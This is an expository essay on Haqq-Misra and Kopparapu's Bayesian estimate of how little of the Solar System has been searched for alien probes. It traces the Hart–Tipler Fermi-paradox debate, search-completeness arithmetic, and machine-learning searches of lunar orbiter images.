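# Haqq-Misra and Kopparapu on how little of the Solar System has been searched for alien probes

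## Hart's argument that other civilizations would already be here

In *On the likelihood of non-terrestrial artifacts in the Solar System*, Haqq-Misra and Kopparapu (2011) argued that small unpiloted probes from another civilization could be in the Solar System today without anyone having noticed, because searches so far had covered too little of it, and too coarsely, to rule them out. The paper, published in *Acta Astronautica* in 2012, bears on a dispute that began in the 1970s over whether the absence of visitors proves that no other civilizations exist.

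The dispute is usually called the Fermi paradox, the apparent conflict between the expectation that other civilizations exist and the lack of any sign of them. The Galaxy has something like 100 billion stars and is roughly 10 billion years old, so if technological life arises at all readily, it should have arisen many times and long ago. The name comes from a 1950 lunch at Los Alamos, where the physicist Enrico Fermi asked "Where is everybody?" Gray (2016), in *The Fermi Paradox is Neither Fermi's Nor a Paradox*, reviewed the recollections of three people at the table and concluded that Fermi was doubting whether anyone can travel between the stars. One of the three, Herbert York, remembered Fermi suggesting that interstellar flight might be impossible or never worth the effort, or that civilizations might not last long enough to manage it. The phrase "Fermi's paradox" first appeared in print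 in 1977, in a paper that credited Michael Hart with the first and simplest answer to the puzzle.

### Fact A and its rival explanations

Hart (1975) began *An Explanation for the Absence of Extraterrestrials on Earth* with an observation that he thought scientists had neglected because it did not come from a measurement: "There are no intelligent beings from outer space on Earth now." He called this Fact A. It concerns only present-day Earth, and Hart allowed that visitors may have come in the past, provided that none of them stayed to settle.

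Hart argued that if there were intelligent beings elsewhere in the Galaxy, they would eventually have achieved space travel and then explored and colonized the Galaxy, as humans have explored and colonized the Earth. But, he wrote, "they are not here; therefore they do not exist." Hart admitted that this argument was too loose, since something else might explain Fact A. He sorted the other explanations into four classes, meant to cover every possibility, and tried to rule out each one.

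Hart first considered physical explanations, which hold that interstellar travel is infeasible. A trip to Sirius at a tenth of the speed of light takes 88 years, and Hart suggested that travelers might use suspended animation, live longer than we do, or spend several generations aboard the ship. He also calculated the fuel needed. A ship of mass M moving at that speed has a kinetic energy of about 0.005 Mc². Fusing a mass F of hydrogen into helium releases about 0.007 Fc². If a third of that energy goes into moving the ship, F is 2.14 M, so the ship and fuel together weigh 3.14 M. Braking multiplies the total by 3.14 again, so the ship must set out with about nine times its own weight in fuel. Hart thought this modest because hydrogen is cheap and abundant. To argue that the voyage would not be too hazardous, he relied on the success of Apollo and Skylab, which is weak evidence because Skylab's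 longest crew stayed in space for only twelve weeks.

Later spacecraft have helped Hart's case. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (Wright, Mullan and colleagues, 2014) points out that human-built probes are already leaving the Solar System, fast enough to travel as far as the nearest stars in about 100,000 years. Their power supplies would be dead long before then, but Wright and colleagues regard that as an engineering problem.

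The second class, which Hart called sociological, contained the most explanations. In these, extraterrestrials could have come but chose not to, or lost the chance through their own doing. Perhaps advanced civilizations devote themselves to spiritual contemplation, destroy themselves in nuclear wars, or have set the Earth aside as a kind of wildlife preserve (the "zoo hypothesis"). Hart objected that a sociological explanation works only if it holds for every civilization in the Galaxy, at every stage of its history after it becomes able to travel, because a single exception would be enough to start the colonization that he says has not happened. A taste for contemplation might explain why the inhabitants of Vega III stayed at home in 600,000 BC, but it would also have to explain why they stayed there in 599,000 BC and 598,000 BC, and why nobody came from Procyon, Sirius or Altair either.

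If there were 10,000 civilizations, a figure Hart used, and each had a 99.9 per cent chance of never colonizing anything, the chance that none of them would colonize would be 0.999 raised to the power 10,000, or about 1 in 22,000. With only ten civilizations, the chance would be about 99 per cent, but Wright and colleagues observe that assuming so few largely concedes Hart's conclusion that intelligent life is rare. They use the term "monocultural fallacy" for the mistake Hart identified, which is to apply an explanation that might fit one culture to all cultures for all time.

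The arithmetic assumes that civilizations develop independently. It would not apply if one cause affected many of them at once, and Ćirković (2009), in *Fermi's Paradox*, prefers explanations of that sort for this reason. A gamma-ray burst, for instance, could set back the evolution of complex life across a large part of the Galaxy without thousands of societies having to make the same choice.

Hart also objected that nobody had proposed a way to test the zoo hypothesis or others like it. Haqq-Misra and Kopparapu later answered part of this objection by distinguishing a version that searches can test.

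### The timing

In the third, "temporal" class of explanations, other civilizations exist but have not had time to get here. To judge this class, Hart asked how long humans would need to reach any given planet in the Galaxy. Suppose that they send expeditions to the 100 nearest stars, all within about 20 light-years, and that the colonies then send out expeditions of their own. If nobody pauses between trips, the frontier moves outwards at the speed of the ships. At a tenth of the speed of light, it crosses most of the Galaxy in 650,000 years. If the pause between voyages is about as long as a voyage, the time roughly doubles.

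Hart rounded this up to a unit of 2 million years and compared it with the age of the Galaxy, about 10 billion years, or 5,000 units. The temporal explanation works only if the Galaxy took some 5,000 units to produce its first species able and inclined to travel between stars, and then produced a second, ours, less than one unit later. Hart thought this possible in theory but highly unlikely. Later calculations, cited by Ćirković, strengthen his argument by estimating that the median Earth-like planet in the Galaxy is nearly 2 billion years older than the Earth.

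Hart's estimate of the speed of expansion has been the more vulnerable part of his argument. In 1981 William Newman and Carl Sagan modelled colonization as a diffusion driven by population growth, and found that with no growth it could take about as long as the Galaxy has existed. Wright and colleagues rejected that calculation and put the maximum below a billion years. Their correction favours Hart, but if colonization took close to a billion years, the coincidence he put at 1 in 5,000 would be about 1 in 10.

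Carroll-Nellenback, Frank and colleagues (2019) raised a different difficulty in *The Fermi Paradox and the Aurora Effect*. Their simulations include the motion of stars and assume that only some planets are fit for settlement. The Galaxy still fills readily under conservative assumptions about ships and launch rates. But if settlements can also die out, the model may reach a balance in which some habitable systems are empty and large unsettled regions surround long-lived clusters of settled stars. Earth could lie in such a region, or settlers could have lived here so long ago that geology has erased the traces. This is the best reason to doubt Hart's claim that there was "no real chance" of the Sun being overlooked. The objection applies most naturally to living settlers, who need a suitable planet and whose colonies may fail.

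### Visitors who left

Hart's fourth class covers the idea that extraterrestrials have reached the Earth, though we do not observe them here now. If they came within the last 5,000 years, he argued, either they could have come long before but every one of them delayed, which needs a sociological explanation, or they arrived as soon as they were able, which needs an even closer coincidence of timing than the one above. A visit 50 million years ago avoids the coincidence but does not explain why nobody else has come and stayed since. Hart treated the suggestion that they are still here in flying saucers as a denial of Fact A and did not discuss it further.

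Hart responds to the idea of visitors who never meant to settle by arguing that every civilization with the opportunity to colonize would have had to decline it. He does not consider, in this part of the paper, a small machine sent to observe and now drifting somewhere beyond the Moon. Because his argument is about settlement, it gives no reason to think that such a machine is absent.

Having rejected all four classes of explanation, Hart concluded that humanity is probably the first civilization in the Galaxy and that a large search for radio messages is "probably a waste of time and money." According to Gray, Senator William Proxmire used very similar grounds in 1981 to cut off the following year's funding for NASA's search for extraterrestrial intelligence, naming a physicist who had extended Hart's reasoning.

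### Tipler's machines

That physicist was Frank Tipler, then in the mathematics department at Berkeley. His paper *Extraterrestrial Intelligent Beings Do Not Exist* came out in 1980 in the same journal as Hart's, and a Catalan magazine published a translation, *Els éssers intel·ligents extraterrestres no existeixen* (Tipler, 1981). Hart's colonists were living beings in ships. His paper mentions robots in only one sentence, as a possible crew for a vessel carrying frozen zygotes, and they do not copy themselves. Tipler replaced the colonists with machines. Ornstein (1982), in *Extraterrestrial intelligence*, remarked that this avoided both the cost of supporting passengers and their fragility.

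Tipler's machine is a self-replicating probe, also called a von Neumann probe after the mathematician John von Neumann, who showed that a device able to build a copy of itself is possible in theory. Tipler supposed that the probe would have roughly human intelligence. It would travel to a nearby star and use material from the asteroids and comets there to build copies of itself and its rocket. The copies would leave for the next stars and repeat the process, while the original stayed behind to explore and report home. It could also build space habitats and, given the right biological knowledge, grow members of its makers' species to live in them.

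Tipler argued largely on economic grounds that somebody would do this. The makers pay only for the first few probes, because those probes build all the later ones from material otherwise useless to the makers. He estimated that exploring the whole Galaxy would cost about 3 billion dollars, a tenth of the cost of the Apollo programme. With the rockets of his day, travelling at about 90 kilometres per second, the exploration would take 300 million years. Probes that moved at a twentieth of the speed of light and needed a century to reproduce would finish in 4 million. The probes would carry on even if their makers died out, so Hart's argument would still apply to a civilization that destroyed itself after launching a single working probe.

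Kipping (2026), in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, extended this reasoning beyond the Galaxy by calculating how often such a wave would have to start to have overrun half the Universe by today. If waves travel at a tenth of the speed of light and the first began 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang, a wave would need to start in only about one in a million galaxies. Kipping also argues that empty regions of the kind Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues found are less likely with machines, which are less restricted in where they can stop. However, he mistakenly credits Hart as well as Tipler with reasoning about self-replicating machines. This error is common in summaries of the debate, and it obscures a change in the argument's assumptions.

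### The narrow premise and the wide one

Hart's argument assumes only that nobody from elsewhere has settled the Earth, while Tipler's makes the much stronger assumption that no extraterrestrial probe is present anywhere in the Solar System. Tipler seems to have recognized the difference. When he lists what his conclusion depends on, he calls the absence of probes a "fact" and puts a question mark in brackets after the word.

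Tipler argued that we would have noticed alien probes in the Solar System. A probe that wanted to make contact could build something impossible to overlook, such as a thousand-mile "Drink Coca-Cola" sign in orbit around the Earth. Probes with no interest in contact would probably have arrived long ago, when the Earth had only single-celled life and there was nobody to hide from, and the asteroid belt should by now be full of their debris. He considered the absence of probes the strongest evidence that extraterrestrials do not exist, but conceded that it was not conclusive, because a sufficiently advanced visitor could stay hidden if it wished. He did not concede that debris could go unseen if it were too small or in the wrong place, or that a probe that came only to observe might leave hardly any.

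Later writers have often treated the two premises as one. Ćirković defines Fact A as the absence of extraterrestrials in the Solar System, though he calls this absence "still an act of faith", given the volume of space involved. *Prior Indigenous Technological Species* (2017) says that artifacts in the Solar System can hardly be ruled out "despite Hart's claim", but Hart made no claim about artifacts. Alex Ellery's *Self-replicating probes are imminent* (2022) states the wide premise outright, arguing that there are no extraterrestrials because there is no evidence of such probes in the Solar System, including the asteroid belt.

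According to *How Much SETI Has Been Done* (2018), the significance usually given to Fact A rests on the assumption that any spacecraft reaching the Solar System would lead to the permanent settlement of the Earth. If so, an unsettled Earth would show that no spacecraft had ever arrived, and the wide premise would follow from the narrow one. Without that assumption, a probe could arrive, send back its reports and stop transmitting, and Fact A would be true the whole time.

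Robert Freitas, who had been writing about self-replicating probes since 1980, called the wide premise an unproven presumption in *Extraterrestrial Intelligence in the Solar System* (1983). *There Is No Fermi Paradox* (1985) broke the argument into steps: if extraterrestrials exist, they are probably here; if they are here, we have probably observed them; we have not observed them; so they are not here, and do not exist. Freitas objected that "probably" has no place in a strict deduction. This is correct but does little to weaken the argument, which can make its conclusion likely without proving it. His objection to the second step is more serious. People would certainly know if settlers had colonized the Earth, but whether they would know about a machine a few metres across among the asteroids depends on how much of the Solar System anyone has examined closely enough to see one.

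## The 2012 paper and its calculation

Haqq-Misra and Kopparapu turned this dependence into a formula for how confident anyone can be that a region of space contains no alien probe after a search of part of it finds nothing. That confidence depends on how thorough the search was and how likely a probe seemed beforehand. For most of the Solar System, it depends almost entirely on how likely a probe seemed beforehand.

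### The probes they had in mind

Astronomers may one day find an Earth-like planet around a nearby star and send an unpiloted probe for a closer look. Haqq-Misra and Kopparapu reasoned that another civilization could send one here in the same way, without leaving home. They call such a probe, working or dead, a non-terrestrial artifact, which distinguishes it from the piloted flying saucers of science fiction. They left out other possible traces, such as mines or nuclear waste on asteroids, because they wanted to consider only what a civilization could do from a distance.

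Haqq-Misra and Kopparapu expected a probe to measure about 1 to 10 metres, a figure they took from Freitas (1983), *If They Are Here, Where Are They?*. Freitas derived it from what the probe would have to do. To detect signs of intelligent activity on the ground from an orbit between the Earth and the Moon, it would need a telescope roughly 3 to 30 metres across. To survive meteoroid impacts for 100,000 to a million years, it would have to be at least 0.2 to 20 metres in size, depending on the length of the stay. An antenna for sending reports home could be from a centimetre to 30 metres wide. Freitas settled on 1 to 10 metres as a reasonable target for a search.

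Haqq-Misra and Kopparapu also gave reasons not to expect very large probes. The gravity of an object 1,000 kilometres across would noticeably affect its surroundings, and sending it between stars might take an impossible amount of energy. The lower limit is less certain because it applies to a machine that watches the Earth from orbit. A probe with some other task, or a fragment of a broken one, could be much smaller.

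Haqq-Misra and Kopparapu also divided the zoo hypothesis into an untestable version and a testable one. In the untestable version, an advanced civilization deliberately hides from us. One proposal they cite is that it surrounds us with an artificial sky that makes the universe look empty. No observation could count against this version, because one can credit such a civilization with any means of hiding. They compared it to a matter of faith and set it aside, without claiming that it is false. In the testable version, probes are here and nobody is hiding them, but we have not noticed them. Exploration can either confirm this version or make it steadily less likely.

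Freitas had already narrowed the search in much the same way. He argued that objects meant to attract our attention are evidently absent, and that nobody can find objects hidden by a superior technology. A search therefore makes sense only for objects whose makers do not care whether we find them.

Deliberate concealment may be partly testable. Crawford (2026), in *Some Thoughts on the Future of Technosignature Searches*, takes up an older suggestion that any spacefaring civilization will produce a great deal of debris. Starlight would push the smallest debris, such as micron-sized grains of unusual alloys, into interstellar space. Even a civilization that kept its ships away from us might be unable to stop these grains from drifting into the Solar System, and some could be in the lunar soil. Finding them would show that spacefaring civilizations had existed, though not that any of them was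 hiding. A thorough search that found none would make it less likely that there had been many civilizations that could be hiding.

Haqq-Misra and Kopparapu say explicitly that they do not want searches for artifacts to take preference over conventional astronomical missions. Space agencies will go on mapping the Moon and Mars for other reasons, and unless a probe turns up, confidence that none are there will grow. Haqq-Misra and Kopparapu suggest only that somebody might check the existing data for odd temperatures or minerals. This modest proposal suits their argument, because looking again at existing data is worthwhile even if the chance of success is tiny. An expensive dedicated search would need some estimate of that chance, which they do not provide.

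### Freitas's objection and Bayes' theorem

Freitas thought that adding probabilities to the Fermi paradox could not repair it. He wrote in 1985 that there are no statistics on extraterrestrials, so any probability one assigns to their existence or their presence here comes before the evidence and cannot establish that a conclusion is true. Haqq-Misra and Kopparapu still used Bayes' theorem, which starts with the kind of probability Freitas distrusted and gives a rule for changing it when evidence arrives. The theorem cannot supply the proof he found missing, but it can show how much a given search should change someone's opinion.

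Gray, who agrees with Freitas that there is no paradox, overstates the case against it when he argues that an incomplete search for radio signals cannot be evidence of the complete absence of technological extraterrestrials. In Bayesian terms, such a search is weak evidence of absence, and its strength depends on how incomplete the search was.

People who search for lost aircraft reason this way. Air France Flight 447 crashed in the Atlantic in 2009, and two years of searching failed to find the wreckage. Stone, Keller and colleagues combined information about the crash with the record of the failed searches to work out how likely the wreck was to lie in each part of the ocean, as they describe in *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447* (2014). Searchers used the result and found the wreck after one more week of searching under water. The wreck certainly existed, so failing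 to find it in one place made other places more likely. When the object may not exist, failure also makes it more likely that there is nothing to find.

The paper's formula assumes that a region contains either one probe or none. The prior odds, T, are the probability that the probe is absent divided by the probability that it is present, before taking the search into account. The search completeness, f, is the share of the region searched finely enough to show an object of the size sought. If there is no probe, the search is certain to find nothing. If there is one, and it is equally likely to be anywhere in the region, the search misses it with probability 1 − f.

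Suppose there are 200 regions, of which 100 contain a probe and 100 do not, so that T is 1. Searchers examine half of each region. They find nothing in the 100 empty regions, and nothing in about 50 of the others, where the probe lies in the unexamined half. Of these 150 regions, 100 are empty, so when such a search finds nothing, the probability that the region is empty is 100/150, or about 0.67.

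To get the general rule, let p be the probability beforehand that a probe is present. Then

P(absent | nothing found) = (1 − p) / [(1 − p) + p(1 − f)]

where the upright bar means "given that". The top line is the chance that the region is empty, and the bottom line adds the chance that it holds a probe which the search missed. Dividing both lines by p, and writing T for (1 − p)/p, gives

P(absent | nothing found) = T / (T + 1 − f).

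With even prior odds, T = 1, this becomes 1/(2 − f), which rises from 0.5 when nobody has looked to 1 when the search is complete. Searching a fraction f of a region and finding nothing multiplies the odds that it contains no probes by 1/(1 − f). Searching half of the region doubles the odds and searching nine tenths multiplies them by ten, but searching a thousandth multiplies them by only 1.001.

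This applies only if the search can resolve a probe. If the images are too coarse to show something a few metres across, the search will find nothing whether or not a probe is there, and the probability of absence stays at its initial value of T/(T + 1). For example, a complete map of the Moon with a resolution of 100 metres would not change this probability.

### Estimates for the Earth, the Moon, Mars and the belts

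Haqq-Misra and Kopparapu then estimated f for several parts of the Solar System and, assuming even prior odds, gave a rough probability that each is free of probes. The last column of the table gives 1/(2 − f) for each of their values of f.

| Region | Search completeness, f | Probability of absence in the paper | Recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | 0.7 to 1.0 | at least about 0.75 | 0.77 to 1 |
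| Moon | up to 0.5 | up to about 0.65 | up to 0.67 |
| Mars | up to 0.1 | about 0.5 or lower | up to 0.53 |
| Asteroid belt and Kuiper belt | at most 0.001 | "almost no confidence" | 0.50 |

The small differences probably arise because the authors read their values off a graph. The text also inverts the search ratio, giving it as the total volume divided by the volume searched, which could never be less than 1. The equations and the graph show the ratio correctly, and the estimates make sense only in that form. For Mars, "or lower" cannot be right, because with even prior odds the formula never gives less than 0.5. "Almost no confidence" for the belts might suggest a probability of absence near zero, but the formula gives an even chance.

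Haqq-Misra and Kopparapu chose the values of f by judgement rather than measurement. For the Earth, they reasoned that people live across most of the surface and would have noticed a probe, and that tracking systems should detect metre-sized objects approaching the planet. They conceded that nobody has searched every cave, jungle and desert, or the whole surface of the ocean, and that the deep sea and the underground are largely unexplored. Fields, Gupta and Sandora (2023), in *Information Gain as a Tool for Assessing Biosignature Missions*, count only a third of the Earth as examined, because of the oceans. With that figure, the formula gives 0.60.

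Haqq-Misra and Kopparapu also mention the Earth–Moon Lagrange points, where the combined gravity of the two bodies could in principle keep a spacecraft in position without fuel. They say the pressure of sunlight would dislodge an object of 1 to 10 metres, so only a probe with working engines could stay. Freitas had drawn nearly the opposite conclusion from earlier orbital calculations, which suggested that sunlight makes little difference to anything larger than about 20 centimetres, in which case dead probes could be there too.

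### What the even odds assume

The 0.50 for the asteroid and Kuiper belts is the paper's starting assumption rather than a finding. Haqq-Misra and Kopparapu chose even odds because they did not know the true ones, and they gave the general formula for readers who prefer another value. Somebody who thinks the odds are 999 to 1 against a probe will put the probability of absence at 0.999 before any search, and a search that finds nothing cannot lower it. Somebody who believes that civilizations are common and Tipler was right about their machines might start at 10 to 1 in favour of a probe. After a fruitless search of a thousandth of the belts, they should still put the chance of absence at about 9 per cent.

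The calculation therefore shows that searches up to 2012 gave people little reason to change their minds about whether there are probes in most of the Solar System, but not that a probe is as likely as not. The first point is enough to support Haqq-Misra and Kopparapu's conclusion that nobody can rule probes out.

Other work gives some reason to think that even odds are too generous. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, examined the Drake equation, which estimates how many detectable civilizations the Galaxy contains by multiplying seven factors, from the rate of star formation to the lifetime of a civilization. Most users enter one best guess for each factor. Sandberg and colleagues instead drew each factor at random from the published estimates, multiplied them and repeated this many times. They found that about 30 per cent of the results were below one civilization,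 and concluded that anyone who takes the research community's views seriously should allow roughly a one in three chance that we are alone in the Galaxy.

They do not apply this to probes, but if there is a 30 per cent chance that nobody else is out there, a 50 per cent chance of a probe on the Moon requires a 71 per cent chance (0.5 divided by 0.7) that the others, if they exist, have left one there. That is high for a single body, though the comparison is rough, because their figure concerns civilizations detectable now and a probe could outlast its makers.

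Lacki (2016), in *The Log Log Prior for the Frequency of Extraterrestrial Intelligences*, spread his starting belief over a very wide range of possible frequencies of intelligent life and arrived at only 18 per cent confidence that aliens exist anywhere in the observable Universe. On that view, the chance of an alien probe on the Moon is at most 18 per cent, so before anyone looks, the Moon is at least 82 per cent likely to be free of probes and T is at least 4.6. Lacki still concluded that searches for interstellar probes from nearby societies seem relatively effective.

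The 2012 paper does not discuss a further problem with applying even odds to each region separately. If the Earth, the Moon, Mars, the asteroid belt and the Kuiper belt each have an even chance of being empty, and the chances are independent, the probability that all five are empty is 1 in 32. Using the recomputed values in the table, with the lower figure for the Earth, raises this only to about 7 per cent. Five apparently neutral assumptions together make it almost certain that there is a probe somewhere in the Solar System, which Haqq-Misra and Kopparapu never argue.

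If the Solar System as a whole has even odds of holding a probe, and the five regions are independent and equally likely to hold one, each region must have an 87 per cent chance of being empty. The Kuiper belt's chance of being empty thus rises from 0.50 to 0.87 without any new observations. Even odds for each region and for the whole can both hold only if probes are either in every region or in none, and in that case a thorough search of the Earth would also show whether the Kuiper belt holds any.

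Fields and colleagues face the same difficulty. They give each of eleven bodies a prior probability of one half, and offer a formula for combining these into a total for the Solar System. If the bodies are independent, the chance that all of them are empty starts at 1 in 2,048. They point out that many bodies still have a probability near 0.5 after all the mapping, and infer that nobody is close to being able to rule out probes in the Solar System. The poor coverage supports that inference, but the 0.5 by itself does not, because it was the prior they assumed.

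The formula also assumes that a probe is equally likely to be anywhere in the region. Freitas thought that a probe sent to study life would park near the Earth, the only known site of life in the Solar System, most likely in orbit around the Earth or the Moon. If half the probability lay in a thousandth of the volume, searching that thousandth would count as f = 0.5, and with even prior odds the probability of absence would rise to 0.67 instead of staying at 0.50. But Freitas considered the Earth's surface an unlikely place for a probe, because conditions there are destructive and the view is poor. If he was right, the Earth's surface is one of the least informative regions in the table, even though it is the best searched.

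### Many probes, and probes that nobody recognizes

The paper's calculation concerns a single object, but a partial search would be much more likely to find one if there were many. Fields and colleagues work out the case of N objects scattered at random, where the chance that a search misses all of them is (1 − f)^N. When f is 0.001, a search has a 99.9 per cent chance of missing a single probe but only a 37 per cent chance of missing all of 1,000 probes. If 1,000 probes and none were equally likely before the search, finding nothing raises the probability of none from 0.50 to 0.73. With 10,000 probes, the chance of missing every one is below 1 in 20,000.

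An incomplete search is therefore much stronger evidence against many probes than against a single observing probe. It counts more against Tipler's expectation of an asteroid belt full of debris than against the testable zoo hypothesis, provided that the debris is large enough to see and is not all in unexamined places.

Fields and colleagues also soften the paper's sharp division between searches that can resolve a probe and searches that cannot. Nobody knows how big an alien probe would be, so they allow for a range of sizes. If there is a 20 per cent chance that a probe is too small for the survey to show, and the prior odds are even, searching the entire surface and finding nothing raises the probability of absence only to 0.83.

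A survey could also photograph a probe without anyone recognizing it. Haqq-Misra and Kopparapu note that a 10-metre satellite and a 10-metre boulder would look alike in images from NASA's Lunar Reconnaissance Orbiter, which was then mapping the Moon at resolutions as fine as half a metre. Fields and colleagues add that a dark probe on dark ground could pass for a rock or a shadow.

The search for Flight 447 seems to have gone wrong in a similar way. According to *Discussion of "Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447"* (2014), an earlier team listening for the aircraft's beacons apparently covered the crash site and heard nothing. The later search succeeded partly because its planners did not rule that area out.

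The 2012 formula doesn't account for the chance that a probe appears in the images but nobody recognizes it. If r is the probability that somebody recognizes a probe that appears in the images, the search misses a probe with probability 1 − fr, so the formula can be corrected by replacing f with fr throughout. For a perfect map of the Moon (f = 1) in which analysts would recognize one probe in ten, the result is no higher than the paper's estimate for Mars, 0.53.

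Haqq-Misra and Kopparapu proposed looking for patches of ground with an unexpected temperature or chemical composition, to raise the chance of recognizing a probe. *Solar System Surface Technosignatures* (Henrique, Sheikh and Fields, 2026) describes another approach, a program that looks for unusual features in the lunar images without any examples to learn from. It picked out the Apollo 17 lander, along with recent impacts and volcanic pits. That is encouraging, but one success with a lander about fifty years old isn't enough to estimate r for a machine that has been gathering dust for a million years.

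## How much had been searched by 2026

In 1985 Freitas estimated that surveys fine enough to show objects of 1 to 10 metres had covered less than 10 per cent of the Earth's surface, 1 per cent of the Moon, 0.1 per cent of Mars and next to nothing of Venus. This came to about 50 million square kilometres and left 99.96 per cent of the Solar System's surface area unexamined. Telescopes searching the space between the planets could not have detected such an object more than 0.01 to 1 astronomical unit from the Earth (an astronomical unit is the distance between the Earth and the Sun), so Freitas concluded that at least 99.999 per cent of the space out to Pluto was unexplored.

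The figure for surfaces is less informative than it looks, because Freitas's total area of 130 billion square kilometres must include the giant planets. Their cloud tops cover about 120 billion square kilometres and could not support a probe. The planets and large moons with solid surfaces add up to less than 2 billion. People had examined about 3 per cent of that solid area by 1985, nearly all of it on the Earth.

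### What spacecraft have photographed since

Lazio (2026), in *Technosignatures in the Solar System*, updated the assessment. He calls an object a probe if it is in orbit or passing through, and a surface artifact if it sits on a planet, moon or asteroid. Either kind may be passive or active, where an active object uses energy to take measurements or send signals. That makes four classes, and an object can move between them, for instance when a component fails. For each class, Lazio tried and failed to falsify the hypothesis that at least one such object is in the Solar System today.

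That result was almost guaranteed, because only a nearly complete search could falsify such a hypothesis. Lazio also doesn't assess how likely the hypothesis is to be true. His review of the evidence is more useful. He lists the best resolution available for each body's surface, and describes these values as representative.

| Body | Best resolution of images |
|---|---|
| Mercury | 250 m |
| Venus | 120 to 300 m, by radar |
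| Moon | about 0.5 m over part of the surface, 100 m everywhere |
| Mars | about 1 m over about 1 per cent of the surface, 100 m everywhere |
| Main-belt asteroids | about 500 m (Ceres) |
| Jupiter's moons | about 10 m (Ganymede and Europa) |
| Saturn's moons | about 1 km or somewhat finer (Iapetus) |
| Uranus's moons | 10 km or coarser, over parts of the surfaces |
| Neptune's moon Triton | 3 km over a third of the surface |

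In an image with pixels 100 metres wide, a 10-metre probe would fill only a hundredth of a pixel. Lazio points out that in images of nearly all of the surface of Saturn's moons, even a structure a kilometre across would take up less than one pixel and would probably go unnoticed. Spacecraft have never photographed most small bodies.

Sheikh, Huston and colleagues (2025), in *Earth Detecting Earth*, calculated from how far away present-day instruments could detect humanity's own technology. They found that even in a favourable case, a bright aluminium lander on one of the Moon's dark plains, a camera like the best one now orbiting the Moon could detect the lander from at most 8,600 kilometres. The Moon is 384,000 kilometres from the Earth, so a search for objects of this size needs a spacecraft at every body it covers.

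Lazio puts metre-scale coverage of Mars at about 0.01, lower than the search completeness of up to 0.1 that Haqq-Misra and Kopparapu allowed in 2012. With even prior odds, coverage of 0.01 raises the probability that Mars has no probe to barely above 0.50. The large improvement in coverage since 2012 has been on the Moon.

### The Moon's unexamined photographs

NASA's Lunar Reconnaissance Orbiter has been photographing the Moon since 2009. Its narrow-angle cameras have taken almost three million images, typically at 0.5 to 1.5 metres per pixel, according to *SomBench* (Patil, Nyirjesy and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a collection of lunar data for machine learning. *PyNAPLE* (2022), on software that finds new craters in these images, describes their coverage as "almost total" between 75 degrees north and 75 degrees south. That band contains about 97 per cent of the Moon's surface.

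The share of the Moon photographed at a metre or better is probably somewhat lower than 97 per cent. "Almost total" is not a measured figure, some of the images are coarser than a metre, and Lazio says the half-metre images cover only a fraction of the surface. But if 97 per cent is roughly right and somebody had examined all of that area, the 2012 formula would give a probability of 0.97 that the Moon has no probe, up from the earlier maximum of 0.67.

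Nobody has examined it all. At half a metre per pixel, the Moon's 38 million square kilometres come to about 150 trillion pixels, roughly twice the number Lazio gives. In *Automated Discovery of Anomalous Features in Ultra-Large Planetary Remote Sensing Datasets*, Lesnikowski, Bickel and Angerhausen (2024) estimated that a person checking one small patch per second would need 17.8 hours for a single image. At that rate, three million images would take about 6,000 years without a break.

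Searching is slow even when people know what they are looking for and roughly where it fell. After India lost contact with its Chandrayaan-2 lander in 2019, finding the crash site took about two months of checking images by eye. When Lesnikowski and colleagues wrote, nobody had found where a probe from Chandrayaan-1 hit the Moon in 2008.

To speed this up, they built the anomaly-finding program mentioned earlier. It divides each image into patches of 64 by 64 pixels, about 32 metres across at the finest resolution. During training, the program compresses 52 million patches from random places on the Moon into short codes and learns to redraw each patch from its code. Because most of the Moon looks much the same, it learns to redraw ordinary ground well but remains bad at redrawing anything rare. A patch's anomaly score is higher the worse its redrawn version matches the original and the more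 unusual its code is.

Henrique and colleagues write that this program found the Apollo 17 lander, but Apollo 17 was not among its test sites. Lesnikowski and colleagues tested it on the landers of Apollo 12, 15 and 16 and the smaller Surveyor 3. The program ranked patches containing fresh craters 327 times better than chance and those containing volcanic pits 239 times better. It ranked patches containing spacecraft only about 2 to 7 times better, because a lander looks much like a boulder from above. Only about one patch in 65,000 showed the Apollo 16 lander, so somebody working down the list from the highest score would still have to look through thousands of patches for each view of it. Surveyor 3, which is 3 metres across and so the closest in size to the probes Freitas had in mind, was among the hardest to find.

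In *A Machine Learning Based Search for Lunar Anomalies*, Kelahan, Angerhausen and colleagues (2026) ran the program on images of all six Apollo landers, including Apollo 17's, and seven other landing or crash sites. It scored most of the patches containing hardware higher than average ground, and did about three times better than chance overall. They suggest that smaller patches would help, because a lander would fill more of each one.

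Computing time is no longer the obstacle. In 2024 Lesnikowski and colleagues estimated that one ordinary graphics processor could scan the whole archive in 173 days, and a hundred rented ones could do it in about two days. But in August 2026, a map of anomalies across the whole Moon was still only a goal for Kelahan and colleagues. Someone would also have to check the results, and the list would probably be long because the landers scored low.

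The change since 2012 therefore depends mostly on what fraction of any probes in the photographs people would recognize. With 97 per cent coverage and even prior odds, recognizing half of them would give a probability of absence of 0.66, almost the same as the maximum that Haqq-Misra and Kopparapu's coverage allowed. Nobody has measured the real recognition rate for unknown objects. According to a 2018 report from a NASA workshop, *NASA and the Search for Technosignatures*, there were no strong quantitative limits on alien artifacts on planetary surfaces, and Henrique and colleagues write that nobody has calculated any since. The workshop did consider the images good enough to rule out cities and other kilometre-scale technology on the Moon and Mars.

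### How long a probe stays recognizable

Even a good photograph of the right place may not reveal an old probe. Lazio warns that surface artifacts much older than about a million years might be hard to recognize as technology. He bases this on *Prior Indigenous Technological Species*, which gives a looser limit. It says that on airless bodies small meteorites will erode and eventually destroy exposed objects over more than millions of years, depending on their size and durability, and that buried objects could remain recognizable for longer.

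Davies and Wagner (2013), in *Searching for alien artifacts on the moon*, are often cited as giving a much longer period. According to EarthSky's summary, they expect dust thrown up by meteorites to make an object hard to find over several million years, and impacts to destroy most unburied objects over hundreds of millions. The longer figure is how long an object might survive, but the shorter one matters more for a search of photographs taken from orbit, because they would not show a machine covered by dust.

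If a probe was equally likely to land on the Moon at any time in the past 4.5 billion years, the chance that it landed within the last 5 million is about 1 in 900. If older objects are invisible from orbit, even a perfect search of perfect photographs has a completeness of about 0.001, the same value the 2012 paper gave the asteroid belt. If objects stay visible for 300 million years, the completeness is about 0.07, and with even prior odds, finding nothing raises the probability of absence from 0.50 to 0.52.

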